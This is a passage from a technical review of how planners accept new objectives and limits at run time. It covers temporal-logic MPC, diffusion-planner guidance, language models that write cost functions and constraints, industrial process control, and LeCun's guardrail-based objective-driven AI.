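Raman and colleagues solve this by keeping past states and commands in the problem as fixed values, so the solver evaluates the whole trajectory, past and planned. The horizon must cover the longest time the formula can refer to, which is 40 seconds for the robot's instruction. With Nav2's steps of 0.05 seconds, that would be 800 steps instead of the default 56.

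Less obviously, a robot can violate a standing requirement even when each of its plans satisfies it. Suppose that, from any moment, the robot must visit its charger within the next ten steps. A planner without a memory restarts this deadline whenever it replans. It can plan nine steps of deliveries followed by a visit to the charger, carry out the first step, and then make the same plan again. If this repeats at every step, the robot never charges, much like the corridor agent that kept putting off its exit.

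Sadraddini and Belta prevent this by storing as much of the past as the formula spans. At each step, their planner enforces the requirement from those past moments as well as present and future ones, so the deadline that began nine steps ago has only one step left. They prove that the robot meets the requirement throughout if the planner finds such a plan at every step, but they don't prove that such a plan will always exist.

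A planner can also postpone a requirement that extends beyond its horizon. If it looks only 5 seconds ahead, it can't check whether the robot will reach B within 10. If it accepts any plan that hasn't yet broken the formula, it may leave too little time to reach B, and if B has no deadline, it can put off the visit forever. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits a long formula into successive intervals and requires the plan for each interval to end in a state from which the robot can still complete the rest. These end states play the same role as a terminal safe set, but they depend on the formula, so a new formula needs new ones.

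An *automaton* is a more compact memory. For the robot's instruction, it could have three states: "A still to visit", "B still to visit" and "finished". Reaching A moves it from the first to the second, and a clock keeps track of the 10 seconds. If the robot's own state is extended with the automaton's state and the clock, a cost for each step can express the order, because the state of a robot halfway between A and B now includes whether it has visited A. A learned terminal value would need the same extra inputs. An operator who changes the formula during a trip also has to decide whether an earlier visit to A still counts.

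### When no plan satisfies the formula

If B is too far away to reach in 10 seconds, the planner can relax the formula by letting the robot stop 2 meters short, letting it take 12 seconds, or dropping B altogether. The right choice depends on the task. Buyukkocak and Aksaray relax deadlines because a robot that has to handle an object in a fixed place gains nothing by stopping short of it. Their planner drops a task only if the robot can't complete it within a tolerance that the user sets.

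In *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, Wu and Lyu (2026) consider a self-driving car that must keep its distance from other vehicles. They prefer to relax the required distance by a limited amount rather than suspend the rule, since suspending it even briefly could be dangerous. Braking hard may be safest for the car itself but may endanger the driver behind it, so their planner also gives each of the other vehicles its own cost and looks for plans in which none of these costs can be lowered without raising another.

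### Guiding a diffusion planner

A *diffusion planner* uses a network trained to remove noise that was added to recorded trajectories. To make a plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little in each of many passes, until a whole trajectory like the recorded ones remains. A *diffusion policy* produces a short sequence of actions in the same way.

The objective of such a network is built into its weights, but an operator can add a new one by *guidance*. After each pass, the system moves the trajectory $\tau$ a little way up the gradient of its robustness score $\rho$:

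$$\tau_{\text{next}} = \text{denoise}(\tau) + \lambda\,\nabla\rho(\tau) + \text{noise},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The network keeps the trajectory realistic, and the formula can be one that it never encountered in training.

In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used guidance to plan for groups of simulated cars, each with its own formula, such as one requiring it to visit three places in order. The network had learned from 10,000 single-car trajectories produced by a mixed-integer planner. Eappen and colleagues report that similar methods satisfy their formulas only 50% to 80% of the time. Their planner therefore checks the exact score of each car's plan and draws new plans, up to 40 times, for any car whose plan fails.

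With 32 cars, the new planner satisfied the formulas without a collision in at least 84% of runs, and planning took about a second. Kurtz and Lin's mixed-integer software, which planned for each car separately, took more than 10 seconds and succeeded in 64% of runs on average. Eappen and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to collisions that it didn't plan for, so the comparison reflects collision avoidance more than the ability to satisfy formulas. The new planner can only handle formulas whose places lie within the area covered in training. The formula's time intervals are measured in steps of the plan, and a car may take longer than expected on each step, so the results show that the cars did things in order but not that they did them on time.

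Many robot policies output only actions, so there is no predicted trajectory to score. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, use a separate world model to predict one. They gave a can-moving policy a new requirement to keep the can within 5 degrees of upright. Over 50 trials, guidance cut violations from 84% to 4%, and the robot still completed every task. Choosing the best of several unguided proposals left violations at 82%. The result is strong for a single "always" requirement, but they acknowledge that the method doesn't yet support long-horizon formulas.

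Guidance needs a gradient to follow, and a goal that is either achieved or not, such as "the light is on", doesn't provide one. In a follow-up, *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues train a second network to predict which event a proposed action sequence will lead to next. An automaton tracks progress through the instruction. The policy proposes several short action sequences, and the controller carries out the one whose predicted event brings the automaton closest to its finished state.

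At each decision, the controller looks ahead only to the next event, so longer instructions are no harder to follow. After training on trips to single goals, a simulated agent completed every test sequence of up to five goals. A simulated robot arm completed 94.3% of trials on average across six instructions that combined actions such as closing a drawer and turning off a light. For three additional limits, such as avoiding a region, adding robustness guidance increased the success rate from 14% to 92.7%, counting only trials that completed the task and obeyed the limit.

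Because the controller looks only one event ahead, it can also choose an event that makes a later one impossible, and Zoellner and colleagues don't guarantee that it will satisfy every formula. The formulas can mention only events that the designers labeled before training. They are written in *linear temporal logic*, which specifies the order of events but not times in seconds, so the robot can be told to go to A and then B, but not to reach B within 10 seconds.

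## Can instructions in ordinary language be turned into costs and constraints?

Few robot users can write a temporal-logic formula, so since 2023 researchers have used language models to translate instructions for them. A person types an instruction, the language model writes or edits the planner's cost function and constraints, and the planner uses them like any others. If the person doesn't like the result, they type a correction. The language model can take several seconds to answer because the planner chooses the robot's movements and can continue with the old objective in the meantime.

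### From a sentence to a formula

Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, had GPT-4 write planning problems for robot arms. Suppose the instruction is "move above the blue cube without touching the red one". One call to the model splits a longer task into steps like this, and a second call turns each step into formulas. In slightly simplified form, the cost is

$$c = \lVert p - (p_{\text{blue}} + (0,0,d)) \rVert^2,$$

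where $p$ is the gripper's position, $p_{\text{blue}}$ is the center of the blue cube and $d$ is the length of a cube's side. The cost is lowest one side length above the blue cube's center. The constraint, which applies at every step of the plan, is

$$\lVert p - p_{\text{red}} \rVert \ge d/2.$$

If the cubes are 4 centimeters wide and sit on a table, the gripper's target is 6 centimeters above the table. None of the planners in this section has a learned value function, so the new cost takes full effect in the next plan.

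Both formulas are easy to get wrong. The paper prints this cost with the opposite sign in front of the offset, which puts the target 2 centimeters below the table, so the planner would press the gripper down into the blue cube. This is probably a misprint, since the code for another task has the right sign, but a language model could make the same mistake and the code would run without an error.

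The constraint is also too weak. It keeps the gripper at least 2 centimeters from the red cube's center, but the cube's corners are about 3.5 centimeters from its center. A gripper 3 centimeters from the center toward a corner would be inside the cube and still satisfy the constraint.

### How much should the language model write?

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 set only the targets and weights for a fixed list of cost terms written by engineers. Each term measured an error, such as the gap between the robot's height and a target height. GPT-4 first described the motion in plain English by filling in a template, then translated the description into targets and weights.

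The system solved 90% of 17 test tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand. Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made movements, solved 50%. A user could also refine the behavior while watching it, and used four instructions to teach the four-legged robot to moonwalk on its hind legs. But the template could not express a cost that changes over time.

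NARRATE let the language model write its own formulas, including constraints. Ismail and colleagues ran each of six simulated tasks 50 times. VoxPoser, one of the methods they compared, has a language model write maps of places to approach or avoid. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | NARRATE | NARRATE without constraints | Code as Policies | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 92 | 50 | 98 | 26 |
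| Arrange cubes in an L | 58 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Build a pyramid | 76 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Clean a pan | 62 | 64 | 22 | 48 |
| Move a wet sponge, two arms | 68 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| Cook a steak, two arms | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constraints helped most where the arm could knock something over. In the stacking task, they cut collision failures from 48% of runs to 2%. In the steak task, a constraint kept the two grippers a fixed distance apart so they could carry a pan between them. Most of the remaining failures came from splitting the task into poor steps, and success was highest when a person wrote the steps.

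*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) also lets a language model write new cost code, here for a wheeled robot among pedestrians, but the model cannot change the collision constraints. A request such as "be faster" needed only new settings and took about 3 seconds, while "follow the closest human" needed a new cost function and took about 7 seconds. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the new cost functions were correct in nine or ten of the ten attempts at each instruction.

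In 60 simulated trips with six instructions, the robot never collided, but it didn't always do what the user probably meant. "Drive carefully" reduced its average speed from 2.5 to 1.4 m/s, but its average closest approach to a pedestrian also shrank, from 22 to 15 centimeters. When the user asked for a distance of at least 1.5 meters, the closest approach averaged 1.16 meters. The request was only a cost, not a constraint, so the planner could accept a shorter distance in exchange for progress. A mistake in units may also have contributed, because the paper's example of a safe-distance cost compares the *squared* distance with the requested one. A request for 1.5 would therefore set the boundary at $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22 meters.

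### Programs with several stages

In *Objectives as Policies*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) return to a fixed library, with 12 kinds of cost term, but let the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, arrange the terms into stages. To put an eraser on a box, for example, the arm has to grasp it, carry it and let go. For each stage, the model chooses cost terms, sets their targets and weights, and defines when the stage is complete. It reviews its draft once. An MPPI planner then runs the resulting program in a simulated copy of the scene. If the attempt fails, the model receives measurements from it and revises the program.

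Lu and colleagues ran four tabletop tasks ten times each in simulation. On the first attempt, the model's programs succeeded in 50% of trials, or 65% when the model reviewed its own work. Success rose to 90% after up to two rounds of feedback and 97.5% after up to five. In one trial, the model had left a cost for holding the eraser in the final stage, so the arm never put it down. The next revision removed that cost, and the arm completed the task.

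| Method | What the language model or policy provides | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives as Policies, two feedback rounds | A staged program of library terms | 90% |
| CoRAL | Costs, revised about once a second during the task | 77.5% |
| ReKep | Constraints between points on objects | 42.5% |
| Language to Rewards | Settings for a fixed template | 27.5% |
| π0.5 | Actions, directly | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Actions, directly | 0% |

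The comparison favors the new method somewhat, because its 90% counts a trial as a success if any of up to three attempts worked. Counting only first attempts, it did worse than CoRAL. The last two rows show trained policies whose training did not include these scenes. On a real arm, programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with the objects moved. Most failures were poor grasps, probably because the simulator's friction was wrong.

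A fixed library limits what a robot can do, as Ismail and colleagues argue, but removing the library in Lu and colleagues' tests reduced first-attempt success from 65% to 35%. Engineers have already tested and scaled the terms in a library, so it makes sense to let the model combine those terms where they suffice and to reserve new code for requests they can't express.

### Writing only the constraints

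Sometimes the user wants to keep the same goal and only forbid something. In *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns prohibitions into short Python functions that return "true" at forbidden points. For a fireplace, the function calculates the heat at each point and returns "true" where it is too hot. The system fills the forbidden region with sampled points, and an ordinary route planner treats those points as obstacles.

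This produced the right answer in all ten runs of each of four simulated household scenarios, including two where the right answer was that no permitted route existed. When GPT-4o and o3-mini-high had to draw the route directly, they always succeeded in the scenario with a hole in the floor, but succeeded at most 10% of the time in the other three. The planner depends on dense sampling. With 100 points per constraint instead of 1,000, it returned invalid routes in two scenarios.

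In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models*, Brosius, Takubo and colleagues (2026) added written mission requirements to a planner for one spacecraft approaching another. One requirement was to stay within 30 meters of the target for at least 15,000 seconds. They tried each of three requirements 100 times. When GPT-5.2 received the existing code and a mathematical description of the problem, 95% to 98% of the trajectories behaved as required, compared with at most 5% without the description. Having another model write out the mathematics first didn't help with these simple requirements.

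Gan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots*, let the model propose values only for a list of weights, speed limits and controller settings. A *safety gate* keeps each value within an allowed range, limits how much it can change from the old value, and blends the result with the old value. Over three simulated obstacles, a combined penalty for tilting, swinging and shocks was 42% lower than with fixed settings and 67% lower than with a trained policy. There were only three runs per obstacle, and most of the gain over fixed settings came from descending stairs.

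The gate protects the robot from extreme suggestions, but it also weakens sensible ones. Suppose an operator wants to lower the top speed from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s. With the paper's default settings, the gate allows a change of at most 0.18, which gives 0.32 m/s. It then adds 80% of that value to 20% of the old one, so the limit stays at 0.356 m/s until the operator gives another instruction. Software that accepts safety limits through such a gate should let stricter limits through unchanged.

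### When the translation is wrong

*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes errors that show up when the code or solver runs from semantic errors, in which the code runs but solves the wrong problem. Semantic errors are more common. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), sending error messages back to the model addresses only 21% to 31% of failures. On problems that combined several requirements, the solver accepted 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct. These were general optimization problems, not robot tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

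*OptArgus* (2026) lists typical mistakes, including an inequality that points the wrong way and a sum over the wrong range. Even experts' examples can contain them. One of the spacecraft requirements limits the *total* change in velocity over the first half of the trajectory to 2 mm/s. The example code in the paper applies that limit to each of the first 100 steps separately, so the total could be up to 100 times the limit.

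Changing a number and solving again can expose such errors. If the required distance from the red cube rises from 2 centimeters to 20, the minimum cost should rise or stay the same, because the constraint is stricter. If the cost falls, the inequality points the wrong way. If nothing changes even at an extreme value, the constraint is probably missing. The survey reports that a test of this kind raised the share of correct formulations by Claude Opus from 22.6% to 31.1%. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) recommends checking which way the cost changes, as well as whether it changes. Neither test would detect that the target is below the blue cube instead of above it, but a picture of the planned path would show the error.

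People leave out requirements that seem obvious. When asked to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle, until Yu and colleagues made it describe the motion first. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) compares each new problem with a standard one of the same type to find missing constraints, such as the rule that whatever flows into a junction must flow out. A trial in simulation also exposes omissions that make the task fail, but it is less likely to expose a missing safety rule that the trial never tests. Rules such as avoiding collisions therefore belong in a part of the problem that the model can't edit.

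**Badly scaled weights.** Martinez-Baselga and colleagues didn't trust the model to set weights directly, so they asked it to rate each term's importance from 0 to 10 and divided each rating by the average. This prevents extreme weights but can undo the change a user asked for. Suppose there are two terms for following the path, two for smoothness and one for speed, all rated 5, so each has a weight of 1. Asked to "be smoother", the model raises both smoothness ratings to 7 but both path ratings to 9, and leaves speed at 5. The average is now 7.4, so the weight on each smoothness term falls to 0.95. Comparing the final weights before and after the change catches this. Lu and colleagues also divide each error by a typical size in the same units, which makes millimeters and degrees comparable.

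**Costs without a useful gradient.** A gradient-based solver can't use a true-or-false function like the one for the fireplace. It may leave the plan unchanged without reporting an error. Software can check for this by calculating the gradient before the robot moves. The remedy is to ask the model for a smooth formula, as Martinez-Baselga and colleagues did, or to plan with MPPI instead.

Instructions can also conflict. With hard constraints, a solver that can prove infeasibility will report that no plan exists. That result doesn't show whether the user asked for something impossible or the language model wrote 30 centimeters instead of 3. With penalties, the planner returns a compromise, and the conflict may go unnoticed.

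### Policies that take instructions directly

A vision-language-action model, such as π0.5, needs no cost function, so it can learn tasks whose success is hard to express as a formula. But the instruction may have little effect on what it does. In *LangForce* (2026), one such model succeeded on 47.8% of trials across 24 tasks, and a version that never received the instruction succeeded on 44.6%. The training scenes were so similar to the test scenes that the image alone was usually enough to identify the task.

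*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) gave a policy random letters in place of an instruction to pick up salad dressing, and the policy made almost the same movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise found that policies given a different instruction, or none, tend to carry out the task they were trained to do in that scene. π0.5 fits this pattern to some extent in Lu and colleagues' comparison, where it succeeded in all ten pick-and-place trials but in none of the 30 trials of the other three tasks.

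Changes of objective often concern how a task is done, such as moving more slowly or staying farther from people. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that current policies are consistently weak at following instructions about *how* to act, even when they complete the task. In driving tests, *Language2Drive* (2026) found that opposite instructions sometimes led to only slightly different trajectories. It also warns that a policy's written reasoning doesn't establish that the policy follows the instruction.

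With a planner, an engineer can read the new cost function and look at the predicted path before the robot moves. A policy has no such formula, so the engineer has to run it, preferably in a simulator, to find out how it responds to an unfamiliar instruction. The same applies when a general-purpose model controls the robot directly. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Agentic Robots* that GPT-6 Astra, used this way, succeeded in 22.5% of trials on 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.3% for the best trained policy they list. But the model has to keep issuing commands throughout the task, and they note the delay and expense. If someone moves a cube, a planner with a written cost function can follow it without calling the language model again.

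## What does industrial process control show about changing limits during operation?

Operators of refineries and chemical plants have been changing the targets and limits of planners during operation since the 1970s. Their experience is the longest practical record of objective changes at run time. The planners rarely need retraining when a target or limit changes, but operators often have trouble understanding the result.

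### From furnaces to whole plants

Engineers at the oil company Shell first used such a planner in 1973 and presented it in 1979 as *dynamic matrix control* (DMC), according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). DMC predicts how a process will behave from its recorded responses to small input changes. Suppose opening a fuel valve by 1% raises a furnace's temperature by 0.5°C after one minute, 0.8°C after two, and 1°C from the third minute on. If the controller opens the valve by 1% now and by another 2% a minute later, the predicted rise three minutes from now is $1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.6$°C.

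DMC chose the valve movements that brought the predicted temperatures closest to the target, with a penalty on large movements. The target wasn't part of the model, so an operator could change it at any time. The first version had no constraints. Shell's engineers soon added them, and by 1983 they had a version that included every limit as an explicit inequality.

Limits matter in a refinery because a unit is often most profitable when it runs right at several of them. If a furnace must stay below 400°C and its temperature varies by up to 10°C, the operator has to aim for 390°C. A controller that keeps the temperature within 3°C of its target allows a target of 397°C. Most of the profit comes from moving the target closer to the limit, not from the steadier temperature itself.

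Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 applications of MPC by 1999, over twice as many as five years earlier. Of the applications that vendors had classified by industry, 67% were in refining. Later slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers put the worldwide total in the tens of thousands. But most controllers in the chemical industry are still simple feedback loops that react to the current and accumulated error without planning ahead, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes.

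### One layer for the target, another for the route

Control engineers call the quantities that a controller adjusts, such as valve openings, *manipulated variables*. The quantities it has to regulate, such as temperatures and purities, are *controlled variables*. A controlled variable can have either a single value to hold, called a *setpoint*, or a range with a lower and an upper limit. Within the range, the controller can choose the most profitable value.

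The usual industrial planner has two layers. The first finds the most profitable steady state within the operator's limits. It is often a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. It needs only the lasting effect of each adjustment, such as a 1°C change for each 1% of valve opening. The second layer is an MPC controller that plans how to move the plant to that state.

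Almost all the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey recalculate the steady state at every control cycle, which in a refinery is about once a minute. They have to because a disturbance or an operator may have changed the problem since the last cycle. Much like a terminal value, the steady state determines where the plan should end. But it doesn't have to be learned in advance, so it doesn't become outdated when a limit changes.

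Suppose a unit makes amounts $a$ and $b$ of two products, which earn 3 and 2 per unit. Its total capacity is 10, and a pump limits $a$ to 6. The linear program is

$$\max\; 3a + 2b \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + b \le 10, \quad a \le 6, \quad a, b \ge 0.$$

The answer is $(6, 4)$, worth 26. If an operator cuts the limit on $a$ to 4, the answer becomes $(4, 6)$, worth 24. The *shadow price* of a limit is the profit the plant would gain by relaxing it by one unit. Cutting the limit on $a$ by two units lowers profit by 2, so its shadow price is 1. Each unit of $a$ that the plant gives up loses 3 but makes room for a unit of $b$, which earns 2.

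A shadow price holds only while the same limits restrict the solution. If the plant can sell no more than 5 units of $b$, cutting the limit on $a$ from 6 to 5 still lowers the best achievable value by 1, but cutting it from 5 to 4 lowers it by 3. The plant can no longer fill the free capacity with $b$, so the best plan is $(4, 5)$, worth 22. An operator who relied on the original shadow price would expect 24.

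### When the plant can't meet every limit

Suppose the customers now need at least 5 units of $a$ and 7 of $b$, but the capacity is still 10. The result depends on how the engineers configured the controller to resolve the conflict.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the requirement for $b$ first | 3 | 7 |
| Meet the requirement for $a$ first | 5 | 5 |
| Equal penalties on the squared shortfalls | 4 | 6 |

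With penalties, both customers get too little. Qin and Badgwell give this as one reason vendors began to rank limits in the late 1980s. Some limits matter much more than others, and consistent weights are hard to find on a large plant. DMC-plus, a later version of DMC, works through the controlled variables in order of rank, as in the earlier example of the pedestrians and the cycle lane. Engineers can also give several variables the same rank so that those variables share the shortfall. Other products drop the lowest-ranked limits until a solution exists.

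Sometimes even ranking doesn't give an acceptable answer. If DMC-plus can't find a steady state in which a quantity such as a tank's level stops rising, it shuts off with a warning.

The ranking can matter even when no one changes a limit. A valve may reach the end of its travel, or an operator may take control of it. The controller then has one fewer variable to adjust and may no longer be able to keep every controlled variable within its range. Industrial controllers check at each cycle which valves and sensors are available and set up the problem accordingly.

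### Why a small change can move the target a long way

The best solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the permitted region. In the first example, suppose the profit on $b$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1. The best corner jumps from $(6, 4)$ to $(0, 10)$, although moving there earns only 0.6 more than staying at $(6, 4)$. A small correction to the model can cause the same kind of jump.

Changing a limit usually moves the target more smoothly, but the movement can still be large. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) gives an example with two manipulated variables. By its figures, relaxing one limit from 0.7 to 0.8 shifts the second variable's target by 25 units, about a third of its planned move of 77, as long as the same limits continue to bind. The second variable has little effect on the limited quantity, so it has to move far to change it. A small change can also make a different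 limit bind, and the controller may then adjust different valves.

Measurement noise shifts the limits slightly at every cycle, so the target may keep moving back and forth. Penalizing changes of target can reduce this. If moving $d$ units of production from $a$ to $b$ incurs a penalty of $0.05d^2$, the price rise in the example moves the target only to $(5, 5)$ in the first cycle. Quadratic objectives also help because their best solution need not lie at a corner. But Qin and Badgwell warn that slowing the target down also slows the plant's response to real disturbances.

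### Operators who can't see the reason

Many operators learned their work with separate control loops, each of which uses one valve to control one quantity. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a paper machine with two moisture readings and two steam pressures. When the second steam pressure reaches its maximum, separate loops keep the first reading on target and leave the second off target. MPC lets the first reading fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. This compromise is correct, but it may look like an overreaction to an operator.

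An operator who doesn't understand such a move may turn the controller off for the rest of the shift. Other operators leave everything to the controller. Forbes and colleagues recommend displaying the predicted values and highlighting the limits that prevent a reading from reaching its target. They also suggest discussing examples like this one with operators in advance.

Siang and O'Connor describe a less obvious problem, in which operators *clamp* a manipulated variable by narrowing its limits to force the controller where they want it. They may do this because the controller's solution seems wrong. Sometimes it is, because engineers entered the wrong costs or the model misrepresents how the variables affect each other. But the controller needs one free manipulated variable for each controlled variable it holds at a limit. If operators clamp enough manipulated variables, the controller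 is still on but can do very little. In the two-product example, an operator who limits $a$ to 4 during a pump repair and forgets to restore the original limit loses 2 in every period without any apparent fault.

Siang and O'Connor's method splits up each limit's shadow price to show which manipulated variable is holding the controlled variable at that limit. In their two-variable example, relaxing one limit by a full unit would let the controller lower the first manipulated variable by 6.5 units, saving 81, but would also require it to raise the second by 251 units, costing 25. The shadow price is the net saving of 56. The saving comes from the first variable, so the method pairs the limit with it. When several limits could be paired with the same variable, an assignment algorithm finds the best overall set of pairs.

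Siang and O'Connor applied the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from a controller with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables. There are more than $10^{33}$ ways to choose 30 binding limits on such a controller, but each manipulated variable's three most common roles accounted for over 99% of its pairings. This makes unusual behavior easy to spot. One manipulated variable was at its lower limit 96.5% of the time, and another 55.5% of the time. These limits might reflect real restrictions or old clamps, so an engineer still has to find out why they are there. No agreed standard defines the correct pairs, and they judged the method's pairs by whether they made engineering sense.

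Operators' confusion about what a controller was doing contributed to a six-hour accident at a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the controller was changing the rate of oxygen production when an engineer's calibration made an important sensor read about 2.6% too low. The controller responded to the false reading, and nitrogen began to block the argon section. The operators didn't recognize that the controller was acting wrongly and turned it off only when an alarm sounded. Their own corrections were then too slow to prevent a serious blockage. The accident disrupted the steelworks that used the oxygen.

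Yang and colleagues later had two trainees supervise a controller that was set up to make mistakes. Neither took over in less than 114 seconds, partly because the plant responds slowly and a wrong decision takes time to show.

### A new operating point may need a new model

Most industrial models are linear and come from a *plant test*, in which engineers move each manipulated variable up and down 8 to 15 times and record the effects. The test can take 5 to 15 days of round-the-clock work. Qin and Badgwell caution that such models can't be expected to predict well outside the tested range. An operator can therefore enter a limit that the controller accepts but that takes the plant to a state where the model is wrong. The shadow prices would be wrong there too, because they come from the same model.

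A common solution is to store several models. Paper mills group similar grades of paper and switch models when production moves between groups. The air separation controller blends four linear models, identified at oxygen flows of 18,000, 19,000, 20,000 and 21,000 cubic meters an hour. In a training exercise, it completed the change from 18,000 to 19,000 in 12 minutes. The plant allows 20 minutes for a change of about this size, and a human operator typically makes 80 to 100 adjustments in that time.

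In *Predictive Control of Wastewater Treatment Plants as Energy-Autonomous Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, Neto, Mulas and colleagues (2025) used a detailed nonlinear model to derive a new linear model for each operating point. Their simulated plant had to produce water for different uses over one year while generating at least as much energy from biogas as it consumed.

| Use of the water | Nitrogen limit (g/m³) | Nitrogen target (g/m³) | Average energy surplus (kWh per day) |
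|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and lakes | 15 | 7.5 | 2,022 |
| Industry and cities | 30 | 22.5 | 2,534 |
| Irrigation | 45 | 37.5 | 2,635 |

The controller switched between these uses without retraining. For the strictest limit, it found an unconventional pattern of aerated and unaerated tanks that no one had programmed. The daily average of nitrogen stayed below 15 g/m³ whenever that limit applied. The controller did this by aiming well below the limit, because the optimization did not include the limit itself as a constraint.

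Relaxing the limit from 15 to 30 g/m³ raised the energy surplus by 512 kWh a day, or about 34 kWh for each g/m³. The next step, to 45 g/m³, added only about 7 kWh for each g/m³. These figures resemble shadow prices but are rough, because the uses fell in different seasons and the controller was not trying to maximize the surplus. Switching from the industrial limit to the strictest one caused a short burst of energy use. The controller had the exact equations of the simulated plant, so it would probably do less well on a real one.

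Even when the limits stay the same, models also become outdated as equipment wears and raw materials change. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in which 33% of MPC users in Japan said that dealing with deteriorating performance was a major problem. They note that many engineers choose very simple models, even if these are less accurate, so that a non-specialist can check whether the numbers are plausible.

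### What carries over to learned planners

The two-layer design could also suit a planner with a learned world model. Nav2 already divides the work similarly, between a route program and a short-horizon planner. Ranked limits would work too, as long as the model predicts the quantities they refer to. The planner could also show operators which limit is restricting the plan and how much relaxing it would improve the objective, though in a nonlinear model this estimate, called a shadow price, may hold only for very small changes.

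The reliability of industrial planners is harder to reproduce with a learned world model. In a plant test, engineers vary every input on purpose, whereas a world model often learns from recordings of whatever an agent happened to do. An engineer can also read from a linear model that opening a valve by 1% raises the temperature by 1°C, but can't read such a number from the weights of a latent model. Linear models miss much of the behavior of complex manufacturing processes, as Lee, Stone and colleagues point out in *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025). Learned models can capture more of it, but they depend heavily on their training data.

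Refineries also have about a minute between decisions, engineers who maintain the models, and simple control loops that keep working when the planner is off. A robot among pedestrians may have to respond correctly to a new limit within a fraction of a second, before a supervisor could notice a mistake and take over.

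## Does a replaceable objective make an AI system easier to keep safe?

Refinery operators can change a limit without retraining anything because the controller stores its objective separately, in a form that can be edited. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, believes general AI systems should work in much the same way. His company, AMI Labs, lists industrial process control among the intended uses of its technology and describes systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

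LeCun calls this *objective-driven* AI. According to the safety argument for it, the system acts only by searching for actions that minimize explicit cost functions, including *guardrails* that penalize unsafe outcomes. People can therefore limit what the system does by adding a guardrail, without retraining it. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun contrasts this with large language models, which he says are made safe by fine-tuning instead of by design.

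### An agent built around its costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketched an agent with a perception module, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that proposes action sequences, a cost module that scores them, and a *configurator* that sets up the other modules for each task. The cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

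The terms $IC_i$ are *intrinsic costs*, which engineers write by hand. For a robot, they could measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. The terms $TC_j$ come from a trained *critic* that predicts future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. The actor uses model predictive control to find the actions with the lowest total cost.

*World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a set of slides for an April lecture, shows the guardrails separately from the task. Guardrail costs apply along the predicted path, and the task cost applies to the final state. Each level of a multi-level plan, such as a journey from New York to Paris, has its own guardrails. LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favor of model predictive control (MPC), using reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from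 the prediction.

Parts of this design already work, but the complete agent is still a proposal. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM plan only to minimize the distance to a goal image. Younger's experiment, in which a planner with a learned world model had to keep a chosen distance from hazards, comes closer to testing guardrails. The guardrails reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

### How much of the objective is explicit?

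The critic learns from the agent's memory, which stores past states with their intrinsic costs, by adjusting its estimate for each state to match the cost recorded some time later. When an engineer adds a guardrail, the critic still predicts the old costs, so it becomes stale like any other learned terminal value. The memory makes this easier to repair, because an engineer could recompute the costs of the stored states with the new guardrail and retrain the critic without any new experience. But those states would still come from the agent's old behavior and might include few that the guardrail forbids.

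The configurator also affects safety, because it chooses the weights. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. It could weaken a guardrail, without changing the guardrail itself, by giving other costs more weight. If passing too close to a pedestrian costs 10 and each minute of delay costs 1, the delivery robot will pass too close whenever that saves more than ten minutes. If the configurator triples the weight on delay, saving three and a half minutes is enough. The slides describe guardrails as implementing safety constraints, but the 2022 formula adds them to the other costs, which makes them penalties. Hard constraints or ranked limits would solve this problem.

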